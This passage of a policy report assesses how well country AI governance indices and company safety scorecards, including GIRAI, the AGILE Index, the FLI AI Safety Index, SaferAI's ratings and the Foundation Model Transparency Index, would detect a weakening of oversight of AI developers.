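| Force | Partial. It marks policies as binding or non-binding, but not whom they bind or with what penalty. | Doubtful. The United States outscored France despite the EU's AI Act. |
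| Use | Fail. It has no fields for inspections, fines or budgets. | Fail. Tran finds formal arrangements in the policy component, but no evidence of whether they work. |
| Subtraction | Partial. Repealed policies stay listed, and editors can record their status and end year. | Partial. Scores can fall, but gains in research or skills can hide a loss in policy. |
| Continuity | Partial. Entries show when someone last edited them, but not what changed. | Partial. Results exist for 2023 and 2024, but the OECD may change the indicators. |
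| Speed | Uneven. Editors can update it at any time, but Order 14179 took over 16 months to appear. | Fail. The scores for 2024 came out in February 2026. |
| Scope | Fail. It has a field for target sectors, but none for the capability of the AI systems a policy covers. | Fail. None of the five components is specific to the most capable systems. |

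## Do country scorecards separate binding rules from soft commitments?

Of the scorecards that rank countries, the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) comes closest to separating binding rules from soft law. It relies on its own researchers, who record whether each rule they find is binding, while the OECD gets much of its information about policies from the governments themselves. The difference between binding rules and soft law is clear in GIRAI's data but has little effect on its scores.

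The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, published the second edition of its index in July 2026. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that the center hired 135 local experts, one in each country the index covers. They searched sources in their countries' own languages for laws, strategies and government programmes from November 2023 to September 2025. Adeleke and colleagues write that a regional supervisor, an independent reviewer and a central data team each checked the experts' work.

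A local researcher can record a repeal that an official would never submit to a database, but every entry needs a public source. If a director quietly stops issuing fines, or a ministry leaves inspectors' posts empty, the researcher may have nothing to cite.

### How the points add up

GIRAI has three pillars. The AI policy pillar covers rules and government programmes. The civil society pillar covers the work of nonprofit groups on AI and their access to policymaking. The third, enabling conditions, uses other organisations' data on matters such as the rule of law and cybersecurity. GIRAI measures each pillar in five dimensions, which count equally. They concern inclusion, ethics and the environment, work and skills, safety and trust, and the government's own use of AI. The overall score is:

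score = 0.6 × policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions

Premium Times' *Nigeria ranks first in Africa, 38th globally in responsible AI index* gives Nigeria's pillar scores as 51.18, 26.94 and 41.76. The index's formula combines these into an overall score of 45.93 out of 100.

GIRAI then reduces a country's score if researchers find credible evidence that its government used AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring. One case reduces the score by 4 percent, and four or more reduce it by 10 percent. Researchers found cases in 35 countries. The penalty concerns governments' own use of AI, so a government would not incur it by losing its authority over developers.

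The policy pillar has 17 indicators, such as Children's Rights, and Safety and Security. Each is worth up to 22 points, of which 16 are for "frameworks" (laws, strategies, guidelines and similar documents) and 6 are for programmes. A framework earns points for:

- Type of document (up to 12 points). A binding law gets 12, a non-binding strategy about 10, a guideline 7 and a draft 1. Between two documents of the same type, the binding one gets one point more.
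- Scope (1 point), if it applies across the economy and not only in one sector.
- Consultation (1 point), if the government consulted the people affected.
- Provision for implementation (up to 1 point), such as a responsible body and monitoring.
- Coverage (up to 1 point), for dealing with the themes that the indicator lists.

In GIRAI, a framework that exempts defence and security loses a tenth of its points. A country's only framework on a subject loses half if it applies just to government or just to private actors. If a country has two, GIRAI averages them. Each programme adds 2 points, up to three programmes.

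In this example, the imaginary country's AI Inspection Act is its only framework for the Safety and Security indicator. The table compares the Act with some alternatives, assuming that each framework earns every point available to its type.

| What the country has | Framework points | Programme points | Indicator score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law, three programmes | 16 | 6 | 100 |
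| Binding law, no programmes | 16 | 0 | 73 |
| Non-binding strategy, three programmes | 14 | 6 | 91 |
| Non-binding strategy, one programme | 14 | 2 | 73 |
| Guideline, three programmes | 9 | 6 | 68 |
| Binding law for private actors only, three programmes | 8 | 6 | 64 |
| No framework, three programmes | 0 | 6 | 27 |

In GIRAI's scoring, a single programme makes up for the whole difference between a binding law and a non-binding strategy. This is misleading in a measure of authority, because no number of programmes would let officials stop the release of a dangerous model. There is a reasonable case for the scoring as a measure of progress towards responsible AI, which is GIRAI's purpose, since a law that nobody has begun to carry out may protect people less than a strategy with staff and money.

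A law that covers only private actors scores well below a non-binding strategy that also covers government, although companies would have to obey only the law. Giving this much weight to government coverage makes sense for an index of human rights, because governments can also violate rights with AI. But it means that a country loses more points for leaving public bodies out of its AI law than for replacing the law with a non-binding strategy.

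Averaging also has odd effects. If the country with the private-sector law publishes a voluntary guideline on the same subject, the halving no longer applies, and its framework points rise from 8 to 12.5. If a country whose law covers everyone publishes the same guideline, its points fall from 16 to 12.5 and return to 16 only if it withdraws the guideline.

### How much binding force is worth

Safety and Security is one of four policy indicators in its dimension, so it makes up 3 percent of the overall score (0.6 × 1/4 × 1/5). Binding status is worth one of the indicator's 22 points. If the Inspection Act became voluntary and nothing else about it changed, the country's overall score would drop by about 0.14 points out of 100.

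An AI law can count towards several indicators, which increases the effect on a country's overall score if the law stops being binding. But even if a country had binding frameworks for all 17 indicators and they all lost their legal force, its score would fall by at most 2.7 points.

One of the enabling conditions is the share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources. Moving from the lowest share among the 135 countries to the highest adds 3 points, slightly more than a country can gain from the binding force of all its AI rules. Adeleke and colleagues report that leaving out the electricity indicator changed the ranking more than leaving out any other.

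GIRAI scores depend much more on whether a framework exists than on whether it is binding. A country that lost all its frameworks could lose almost 44 points, but one that replaced every binding law with an equally thorough strategy would lose only about 5.5. A country with strategies and programmes for all 17 indicators but no binding rules could earn 54.5 points, slightly more than the United States' total score of 53.34.

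### What the second edition found

The findings are more useful here than the scores because many of them count binding and non-binding rules separately. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, 164 of 215 recent AI-related frameworks (76 percent) are non-binding.

GIRAI also counts "cases", each of which is one subject that a framework covers in one country. In the Global North, 58 percent of cases are binding, compared with only 22 percent in the Global South, where coverage is growing fastest. Between the two editions, the average number of subjects that a country in the Global South covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7, mostly through soft law, which gives authorities no power to compel anyone.

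Vilas Dhar, the president of a foundation that funds AI projects, writes in a foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (GIRAI) that the EU's AI Act accounts for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections countries gained since the first edition. GIRAI treats the Act as equivalent to a national law, so one EU decision can affect the scores of many countries at once. Dhar also notes that 126 of the 135 governments show some commitment to responsible AI, but only 28 countries have built independent oversight bodies.

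The average score is about 35 out of 100, but many of the points are available for soft law, so the score doesn't measure how much authority the average government has over AI. The headline findings also leave out losses. The Center's press release reports 306 new cases of subjects covered by frameworks since the first edition but doesn't say how many cases lapsed, so readers can't work out the net change from the release.

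### A programme is not a power in use

Researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45 percent of such cases in the Global South. "Implementation" here means at least one programme, project, institution or activity that the government ran, funded or required. A testing laboratory or a training course would count. Adeleke and colleagues say that GIRAI does not directly assess whether these measures work.

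The share of rules that authorities enforce is presumably lower than 55 percent. The African results are consistent with this. Governments there had implemented 66 percent of frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20 percent of those on ethics and sustainability. One likely reason is that a ministry can start a coding course far more easily than investigate a discriminatory algorithm.

GIRAI checks whether a law names a body to implement it and provides for monitoring. It also covers budgets, but only for policies, strategies and white papers, not for laws. So if the inspectorate in the imaginary country lost half its budget, or its director stopped issuing fines, the score would stay the same as long as the inspectorate and its programmes still existed.

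GIRAI's subject matter is also poorly suited to detecting a decline in control over the most capable AI systems. The index is based on human rights and a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, and it does not assess individual AI systems or the conduct of AI companies. Its indicators cover matters such as gender equality, public procurement and access to redress. None is specific to advanced models, although the indicators on Safety and Security and on Impact Assessments may capture some rules that apply to them.

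Rules for a single industry can also count towards many subjects. IDFI, which coordinated the first edition's research in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, found only one government document relevant to AI governance in Georgia (*Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results*, 2024). The document, a central bank order on managing the risks of statistical and AI models, applied only to finance but addressed five of the nine governance themes. The second edition takes off a point for covering one sector, and halves the points if the document is a country's only framework and applies just to private actors. But a country could still score on several indicators for its banking rules while having no rules for the companies that build AI.

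### From fifth place to 27th

The United States ranked fifth in the first edition of GIRAI and 27th in the second. Some of that drop may reflect a change in policy, since President Biden's order on AI safety was in force at the end of the first edition's evidence period and President Trump revoked it during the second. But we can't tell from the overall scores how much of the drop was due to policy, because almost everything about the index also changed between editions.

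The first edition, which Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024) describe in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, had 19 themes and different pillars. Three of the changes since then could have moved the American score without any change in American policy:

- The old index gave credit for the work of universities and companies on responsible AI. The new one counts only civil society organisations. This probably hurt countries with many universities and AI companies.
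- International cooperation was the highest-scoring theme in 2024. It has no indicator of its own in 2026.
- The old index multiplied each pillar's score by a coefficient that reflected conditions such as the rule of law and freedom of expression. These conditions now form a pillar of their own, with different sources, and affect the total in a different way.

A country's rank also depends on how other countries score. Of the 26 countries ahead of the United States in 2026, 16 belong to the EU and could count the AI Act toward their scores, so they could have overtaken it even if American policy had not changed. The Act did not guarantee a higher rank, though. The Netherlands ranked first in the first edition (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024) and fifth in the second. Dutch oversight of AI probably did not weaken in those two years, since the EU adopted its main AI law during that time.

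Adeleke and colleagues don't compare overall scores across editions, because a difference could reflect a change in the country or in the method. For 14 of the 38 indicators, however, users can check whether a country had a framework in each edition, what type it was, whether it was binding, and whether the government had at least one programme. A researcher could find out, for example, whether the United States lost a binding framework on human oversight. Such a loss would be evidence of a decline, but researchers couldn't tell how many of the 22 places it explains. Even the 2026 rank is uncertain, since it varies between 21st and 33rd under the alternative calculations the publishers tested.

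Politicians interpret changes in rank less carefully. Premium Times reports that Nigeria's minister for the digital economy welcomed the country's rise of 42 places as a reflection of "deliberate work" on AI. He may be partly right, since Nigeria did publish an AI strategy in 2025. But a change in rank, including a fall of 22 places, doesn't prove that a country has progressed or declined.

The gap between editions is another problem. Adams and colleagues planned to publish GIRAI every year until 2030, but the second edition came out 25 months after the first, and until then the 2024 scores were the latest available. The evidence in the second edition was 9 to 32 months old at publication. Government grants pay for much of the work, and the American aid agency USAID, which supported the first edition, is not among the funders of the second.

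The two evidence periods are consecutive, with no gap between them. But according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026), researchers only began collecting evidence in September 2025, the last month of the second period, so they were looking back over almost two years. The scoring table has categories for adopted and draft frameworks but none for frameworks that a government adopted and later revoked, so a rule introduced and revoked within the period might not show up in the score.

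### Twelve questions about democratic values

The AI and Democratic Values Index is simpler and appears more often. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) has published it every year since 2021. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) covers 80 countries in almost 1,500 pages, with more than 7,000 footnotes. Over 1,000 participants in its policy clinics contributed. Like GIRAI, the index doesn't depend on governments to report on themselves.

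CAIDP adds up each country's points on twelve questions and sorts the countries into tiers. If the imaginary country abolished its inspectorate, it could lose the point for having an independent oversight body, which is 8 percent of the maximum. Its GIRAI score would fall far less. Removing the responsible body from a law lowers the score on each indicator by half a point out of 22, which for Safety and Security is about 0.07 percent of the overall score.

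This simple scale is less suited to detecting gradual change. An inspectorate that has lost half its budget is still an independent agency, so the answer might well remain "yes". An assessor could change it to "partly", but the scale has no further step between that and abolition. Tiers make the scale coarser still, because a country can lose half a point and stay in the same tier.

CAIDP's ratings can go down, because an answer can change from "yes" to "partly" or "no". But a lower total alone wouldn't establish that oversight had weakened. The assessors might have judged the same facts more strictly, or the country might have lost the point on a question unrelated to oversight. To find the reason, readers would have to compare the answers in two editions and then check the country's chapter. The chapters have room to explain such changes, unlike a downloadable table of scores.

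The publicity for the 2025 edition focused on leaders and advances. It named Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as the top countries, and the first key development it listed was that 41 countries had endorsed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject. Endorsing the treaty is policy activity, but it gives no authority the power to inspect a developer, at least until a country ratifies the treaty and puts it into its own law.

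### How the AGILE Index can hide a decline

The AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) began in February 2024 with 14 countries. The 2025 edition covers 40 countries and has 43 indicators, grouped into 17 dimensions and four pillars. It draws on policy documents, governance practices, research output and exposure to AI risks. In *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), the World Economic Forum recommends such indices as a way to build trust in AI through enforceable systems. But a composite score that combines regulation with research output can rise while enforcement weakens, as the OECD's can.

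A more specific problem is that the AGILE Index fills some gaps in its data with estimates from a country's past performance. This common form of imputation works well when data are missing by accident. If a statistics office publishes its figures late one year, the previous year's figure is probably close.

Data on oversight are less likely to go missing by accident. Suppose an indicator draws on the imaginary inspectorate's annual report, and the country scores 80 on it. The government then cuts the inspectorate's budget, and the staff stop publishing the report. The true value falls to 60 the next year and 40 the year after, but the index carries forward the old score of 80. If the report returns in the fourth year and the true value is still 40, the score halves in one year. Readers would see a sudden collapse instead of a slow decline, and two years late. If the report never returned,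 they might not see the decline at all.

GIRAI partly avoids this. Its policy indicators use no imputation, and a country scores zero if researchers find no framework or programme. A secretive government may therefore score worse than it deserves, but for detecting decline this is probably the better error. GIRAI does fill gaps in its enabling conditions pillar, first with earlier data from the same source and otherwise with the average for similar countries. These gaps are few, as the data cover 96 percent of countries on average. They are largest for labour rights and access to public information, where the source covers only 116 of the 135 countries.

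The AGILE Index's only two editions also aren't directly comparable, because its method changed after the pilot. The number of countries nearly tripled, but even for the original 14, a different score in 2025 could reflect the new method.

### Results on the seven tests

| Test | GIRAI | AI and Democratic Values Index | AGILE Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Partial. Losing a law lowers the score, but withdrawing a weak guideline can raise it. | Partial. Answers can change from "yes" to "partly" or "no", but few steps are available. | Doubtful. Research output can offset weaker rules. |
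| Force | Pass in the data, weak in the score. Binding status is one point out of 22. | Partial. It asks about an independent oversight body, but a "yes" does not show what the body can compel. | Doubtful. The total mixes rules with research and risk exposure. |
| Use | Fail. It records programmes, not inspections, orders or fines. | Weak. Chapters can describe enforcement, but the score has little room for it. | Doubtful. It considers governance practices, but a single total can hide a fall in enforcement. |
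| Subtraction | Partial. A lost framework costs points, but the scoring table has no category for revoked or postponed ones. | Partial. A country can lose points, though a weakened body may still earn a "yes". | Fail where it fills gaps from past performance. |
| Continuity | Fail for overall scores. Partial for 14 indicators. | Mostly pass. CAIDP has published it every year since 2021. | Fail. The method and the countries changed after the first edition. |
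| Speed | Fail. The evidence was 9 to 32 months old at publication. | Mostly pass. The edition of April 2025 covers developments in 2024. | Partial. Estimated values can be older than the edition. |
| Scope | Fail. No indicator is specific to the most capable systems. | Fail. The focus is on democratic values, not on the most capable systems. | Doubtful. It compares countries' AI governance in general. |

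## What do company safety scorecards measure?

Scorecards that grade AI developers cover the most capable AI systems better than any country index does, because they directly assess the firms that build those systems. But a company's conduct is different from outsiders' power over it. A developer can test its models carefully for years even if no public body has the authority to require it.

Three scorecards have enough published detail to check against the seven tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their overall safety practices. SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, rates companies' safety frameworks, which are their written policies on what AI risks they will test for and how they will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains SaferAI's method and scores twelve companies.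 The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents its third and latest edition.

| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | Seven outside experts | SaferAI's researchers | Researchers at Stanford and other universities |
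| Evidence | Public documents, test results, news reports and a company survey | The text of safety frameworks | Companies' own reports, or public documents |
| Items | 37 indicators in 6 domains | 65 criteria in 4 dimensions | 100 indicators in 3 domains |
| Highest score | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, 34% | IBM, 95 out of 100 |
| Lowest score | Mistral, F | Cohere, 8% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 out of 100 |

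### How the graders reach a score

The AI Safety Index depends most on personal judgment. The institute's staff collect evidence on each company and send it to a panel that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. Reviewers give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about, and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domains. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

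In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small differences in score can change a letter grade. The report's table gives OpenAI a C for its 2.28, but the report's text gives it a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) repeated the C.

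SaferAI's researchers compare each framework with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They score each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, and a firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Criteria have different weights, but the four dimensions (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process) count equally. The median company scored 18 percent before SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026.

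SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks, so a company with good safety practices scores badly if its document is thin, and a company can score well even if it breaks its promises. This partly explains why Meta (21 percent) scored just above Google DeepMind (20 percent), while the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

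The Transparency Index has the simplest scoring. Each indicator is worth one point and covers whether a developer has disclosed a particular fact, such as the amount of computing it used to train its model. Two team members score every answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89 percent of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

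### What companies say, do and can be made to do

The 37 indicators of the AI Safety Index fall into three groups, judging by their published definitions.

| What the indicator concerns | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company says or discloses | 18 | 49% | Its safety framework, its whistleblowing policy, the voluntary pledges it has signed |
| What a company does | 18 | 49% | Testing for dangerous capabilities, results on safety benchmarks, its response to incidents |
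| What an outsider can compel it to do | 1 | 3% | Its legal structure and mandate |

The single indicator in the last group covers whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. Even this indicator provides little information about public authority, since the people able to enforce such a commitment might be trustees or shareholders.

Some of the other choices are debatable. One indicator gives companies credit for signing the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary but can be used to show that they comply with the AI Act. Another covers reporting serious incidents to governments, but it mixes public commitments with a company's record of reporting. Both have some connection to law, but moving them to the last group would raise its share to only 8 percent.

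Outside testing counts as a company practice, because the company decides whom to invite and can stop inviting them. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. SaferAI gave all twelve companies a zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The institute gives reviewers background summaries of relevant provisions in the EU's Code of Practice and in state laws from California, New York and Illinois, but tells them not to treat the summaries as a grading standard. If California repealed its law, the summary would get shorter, but none of the 37 indicators would directly record the repeal.

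The index has no indicator for new uses of public power either. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, under an export-control directive within days of its release. The Future of Life Institute describes this use of binding authority in the introduction to its report, but no indicator covers whether a government can suspend a company's model.

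### Did companies disclose less in 2025?

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own project, leads with a fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Most of this fall came from a change in which companies the team scored, so it is weaker evidence of decline than it looks.

| Companies | Average 2024 | Average 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
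| All companies scored (14, then 13) | 58 | 40.7 | −17.3 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven of those nine that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

Five companies that had averaged about 63 in 2024 were not in the 2025 edition. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. If the nine companies present in both years had kept their 2024 scores, the overall average would still have fallen to about 45. The change of companies therefore accounts for about 13 points of the 17-point drop, and lower scores among the nine account for the other 4.

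Lower scores don't always mean less disclosure, because the team also collected its evidence differently. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but the team had to write the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Reports by the team score about half as high on average as reports by companies, partly because a company can add unpublished information. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, which alone lowered the average of the nine by 4 points. Part of that drop reflected a real loss of openness, since Mistral's main model was no longer free to download in 2025.

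The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times barely changed, but some individual scores changed a lot. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14.

The questions changed as well. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. The old index gave a point for almost any clear description of what a model could do. The new one requires a list of the capabilities the developer specifically trained for, so a company that published the same description in both years could lose the point. A few questions became easier. For example, the team now asks only for a developer's five largest data sources of each kind.

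There were real losses of disclosure too. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

- AI21 Labs had published the size of its training data, the computing it used and its carbon emissions. It published none of these for its newer model.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power, and no longer did.
- Meta had given both the type and the number of chips it trained on, and now gave only the type.
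- OpenAI had described how it enforces its usage rules, with warnings, suspensions and bans. Its newer document said much less.

These examples are not a complete count, so they don't show how much stricter questions, different reporting and less disclosure each contributed to the remaining 4 points. The questions mostly became stricter, so less disclosure by the same companies probably explains fewer than 4 of the 17 points.

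Participation is arguably better evidence of a decline than the average score, because it doesn't depend on the questions. In 2024 the team contacted 19 companies, and 14 submitted reports. In 2025 it contacted 23, and only 7 submitted reports, all of which had taken part before. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

### When companies rewrote their promises

Safety frameworks provide a more direct test because companies publish new versions and readers can compare the wording. Three companies removed or softened commitments in 2025 and 2026.

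xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a new version in August. The draft promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but the new version only said that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency became a statement that xAI may do so. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from the draft, after its model Grok 4 had exceeded the ones for cyberattacks.

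Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September 2025. Version 2.0 said the company would update its safety arguments as it learned more about a model, while version 3.0 said it may do so if it considers this necessary. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils that oversaw the framework, but version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.0 added a provision letting the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

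In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. The AI Safety Index describes the replacement as a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its reasons at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for their changes.

SaferAI's researchers noticed the changes by xAI and Google DeepMind and lowered the scores on the affected criteria, but the overall scores hardly moved. xAI scored 18 percent in mid-2025, before the rewrite, and 16 percent afterwards. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent both times. Its new framework also covered more risks, such as AI that manipulates people, and the points for these additions may have offset the losses.

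The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has a domain for safety frameworks, so comparing three editions can show whether reviewers lowered the companies' grades. The earlier grades come from the July and December 2025 editions.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D | August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C | September 2025 |
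| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- | February 2026 |

None of the three companies' grades fell in the first edition after that company's rewrite. xAI's grade stayed the same, and the other two rose. xAI and Google DeepMind slipped in the following edition, but by then the reviewers had about six more months of evidence on other matters, so the cause is uncertain. Anthropic's overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66.

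The reviewers noticed Anthropic's change. One wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute's main recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse it. The report also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause. As in Stanford's AI Index, the loosening appears in the commentary but not in the numbers.

There are several possible reasons. The new Anthropic framework was the most detailed of all, with definitions, risk levels and outside reviews of its risk reports, and reviewers may have given these more weight than the lost pledge. Robert Trager had also joined the panel since the previous edition. Finally, averaging weakens any one reviewer's objection. If one of five reviewers lowers a company's grade in a domain from B to C because of a broken pledge, the average falls by 0.2 points, less than the difference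 between a B and a B-.

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use. The institute only added an indicator for military use in July 2026, so it has no earlier assessments on that indicator to compare.

### Standards, rivals and past promises

Whether a scorecard registers a broken promise depends partly on what graders compare the company with.

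A fixed standard describes good practice regardless of what companies currently do. SaferAI uses one, and the institute also asks its reviewers to grade against absolute standards. This makes scores comparable over time, but companies already far below the standard have few points left to lose. xAI scored 5 percent for treating risks, so abandoning every remaining commitment in that dimension would have lowered its overall score by only about one point. A fixed standard can also miss drift. If a company keeps the same framework while its models become much more dangerous, its score stays the same unless the graders raise their expectations.

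Comparing companies with their rivals shows what is feasible. SaferAI calculates that a framework combining the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51 percent, almost three times the median. But if all companies weaken their promises together, their ranks don't change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked first, second and third in every edition of the AI Safety Index from July 2025 to July 2026, although all three had weakened their pledges to pause by the last edition.

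Comparing each company with its own past promises would have detected all three rewrites. None of the scorecards bases its total score on this comparison, although SaferAI's researchers made it separately for xAI and Google DeepMind. The comparison would favor companies that made no promises, because they would have none to break, so it works best alongside a fixed standard.

Wang and others audited whether 16 companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the Biden administration. The weakest evidence concerned the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. They found that 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. That doesn't prove that those companies broke the promise, because a company can protect its weights without describing how. In the 2025 Transparency Index, 8 of 13 companies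 disclosed their security measures for weights, some for the first time because the index's team had asked.

The commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul are easier to check, because they included publishing a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks from twelve companies and named six that had signed but not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. A company may also publish a framework and not follow it. xAI's framework committed it to sharing its models' test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports them.

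### The case for grading companies

Public grades can influence companies where few laws apply. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators because the index's team asked them for reports. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025, despite its recent losses. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the AI Safety Index's survey for the first time.

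But the pressure seems uneven. In 2026 xAI stopped answering the institute's survey, and four of the nine companies did not respond. The three highest scorers on the Transparency Index all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know what they are buying. Wan and colleagues think the largest developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Grades may therefore work best on companies whose customers already care about what the grades measure.

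Expert graders also notice changes that a count of laws or documents would miss. xAI had one framework both before and after its rewrite, so a count would have shown no change, but SaferAI's researchers saw that "would" had become "may".

This kind of reading is becoming more important because some laws now refer to companies' frameworks. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues write that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator may be able to enforce a statement that the company "will" have its safeguards tested, but probably not a statement that it "may". A company could then reduce its legal obligations by editing its framework, without any change in the law. SaferAI's ratings of individual criteria could detect this, but an index of countries would not.

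### High grades without outside power

A company can get a high grade even if no outsider has power over it. IBM's 95 points on the Transparency Index mean that it discloses almost everything the index covers, not that anyone could stop it from releasing a model. Conversely, Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index even though it is based in the EU, which has one of the strictest AI laws in the world.

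Grades aren't completely independent of the law, however. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published frameworks, largely reflect China's regulatory environment. If China loosened its rules, those grades might fall. But both companies received only a D-, and DeepSeek failed under the same national rules.

Company scorecards can also miss a loss of oversight and register only its later effects on companies' behaviour. Suppose a developer in the imaginary country has an A for safety when parliament repeals the AI Inspection Act. The developer keeps testing its models out of habit, so its grade doesn't change. Two years later a competitor overtakes the developer, which then cuts its testing to save time. Its grade falls, but the inspectorate that could have stopped the cuts no longer exists.

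Outsiders also can't verify much of the evidence. The institute says it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it can't assess some critical practices, such as spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. An inspectorate with legal powers could demand the records.

### Results on the seven tests

The tests concern public oversight, which none of these scorecards was designed to measure. Scorecards that can detect a company loosening its own rules get partial credit in the table.

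| Test | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Partial. Grades can fall, but Anthropic's framework grade rose after it dropped its pause pledge. | Mostly pass for company promises. Softer wording lowers a criterion's score, though additions elsewhere can hide this in the total. | Partial. Withdrawing information costs points, but stricter questions do too. |
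| Force | Fail. One indicator in 37 concerns enforceable commitments. | Partial. It separates firm promises from vague ones, but not legal duties from voluntary ones. | Fail. A disclosure earns the same point whether or not the law requires it. |
| Use | Fail. No indicator covers inspections, orders or fines by public authorities. | Fail. It covers only what companies have written. | Fail. It covers what companies disclose, not what regulators do. |
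| Subtraction | Partial. Reviewers can mark down a dropped promise, but a repealed law has no indicator. | Partial. A deleted promise loses its points, but a repealed law does not affect the score. | Partial. A company loses the point for information it stops publishing, if the question is still there. |
| Continuity | Mostly pass. The 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the previous one, but reviewers set their own weights. | Partial. The first edition used a wider range of documents. SaferAI now keeps its method fixed. | Fail between 2024 and 2025. Only 9 of 100 indicators stayed the same. |
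| Speed | Pass. It appears twice a year, and the latest edition came out within two months of its evidence deadline. | Mostly pass. SaferAI rescored two frameworks after rewrites and updated its ranking in July 2026. | Partial. The 2025 edition covered models chosen in May and came out in December. |
| Scope | Partial. It covers the developers of the most capable systems, but not public rules for them. | Partial. It covers companies' own rules for severe risks, but not public rules. | Partial. It covers major developers' disclosures, but not public rules. |

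## What did the indices show when oversight was loosened in 2025 and 2026?

Since January 2025, governments in the United States and Europe have lawfully revoked, postponed or narrowed several AI rules. The European Commission has also gained new powers over AI developers. Comparing these events with what the indices recorded is a harder test of the indices than reading their methods. The table lists the main changes.

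| Step | Date | Effect on binding authority |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | January 2025 | Loss. The order's reporting requirements for advanced models end. |
| The Trump administration rescinds an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion | May 2025 | Loss. New licensing rules for advanced chips and some AI models end. |
| The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute | June 2025 | Little or none. The institute could not compel developers. |
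| Texas passes a narrowed AI law | June 2025 | Small gain, though much smaller than the original proposal. |
| Colorado postpones its AI Act | 2025 | Delay. Key duties move to mid-2026. |
| Trump orders federal agencies to challenge state AI laws | December 2025 | Threat. The state laws stay in force for the time being. |
| The EU's "digital omnibus" amends the AI Act | July 2026 | Mixed. Many high-risk duties start 16 months later, but the law adds new bans. |
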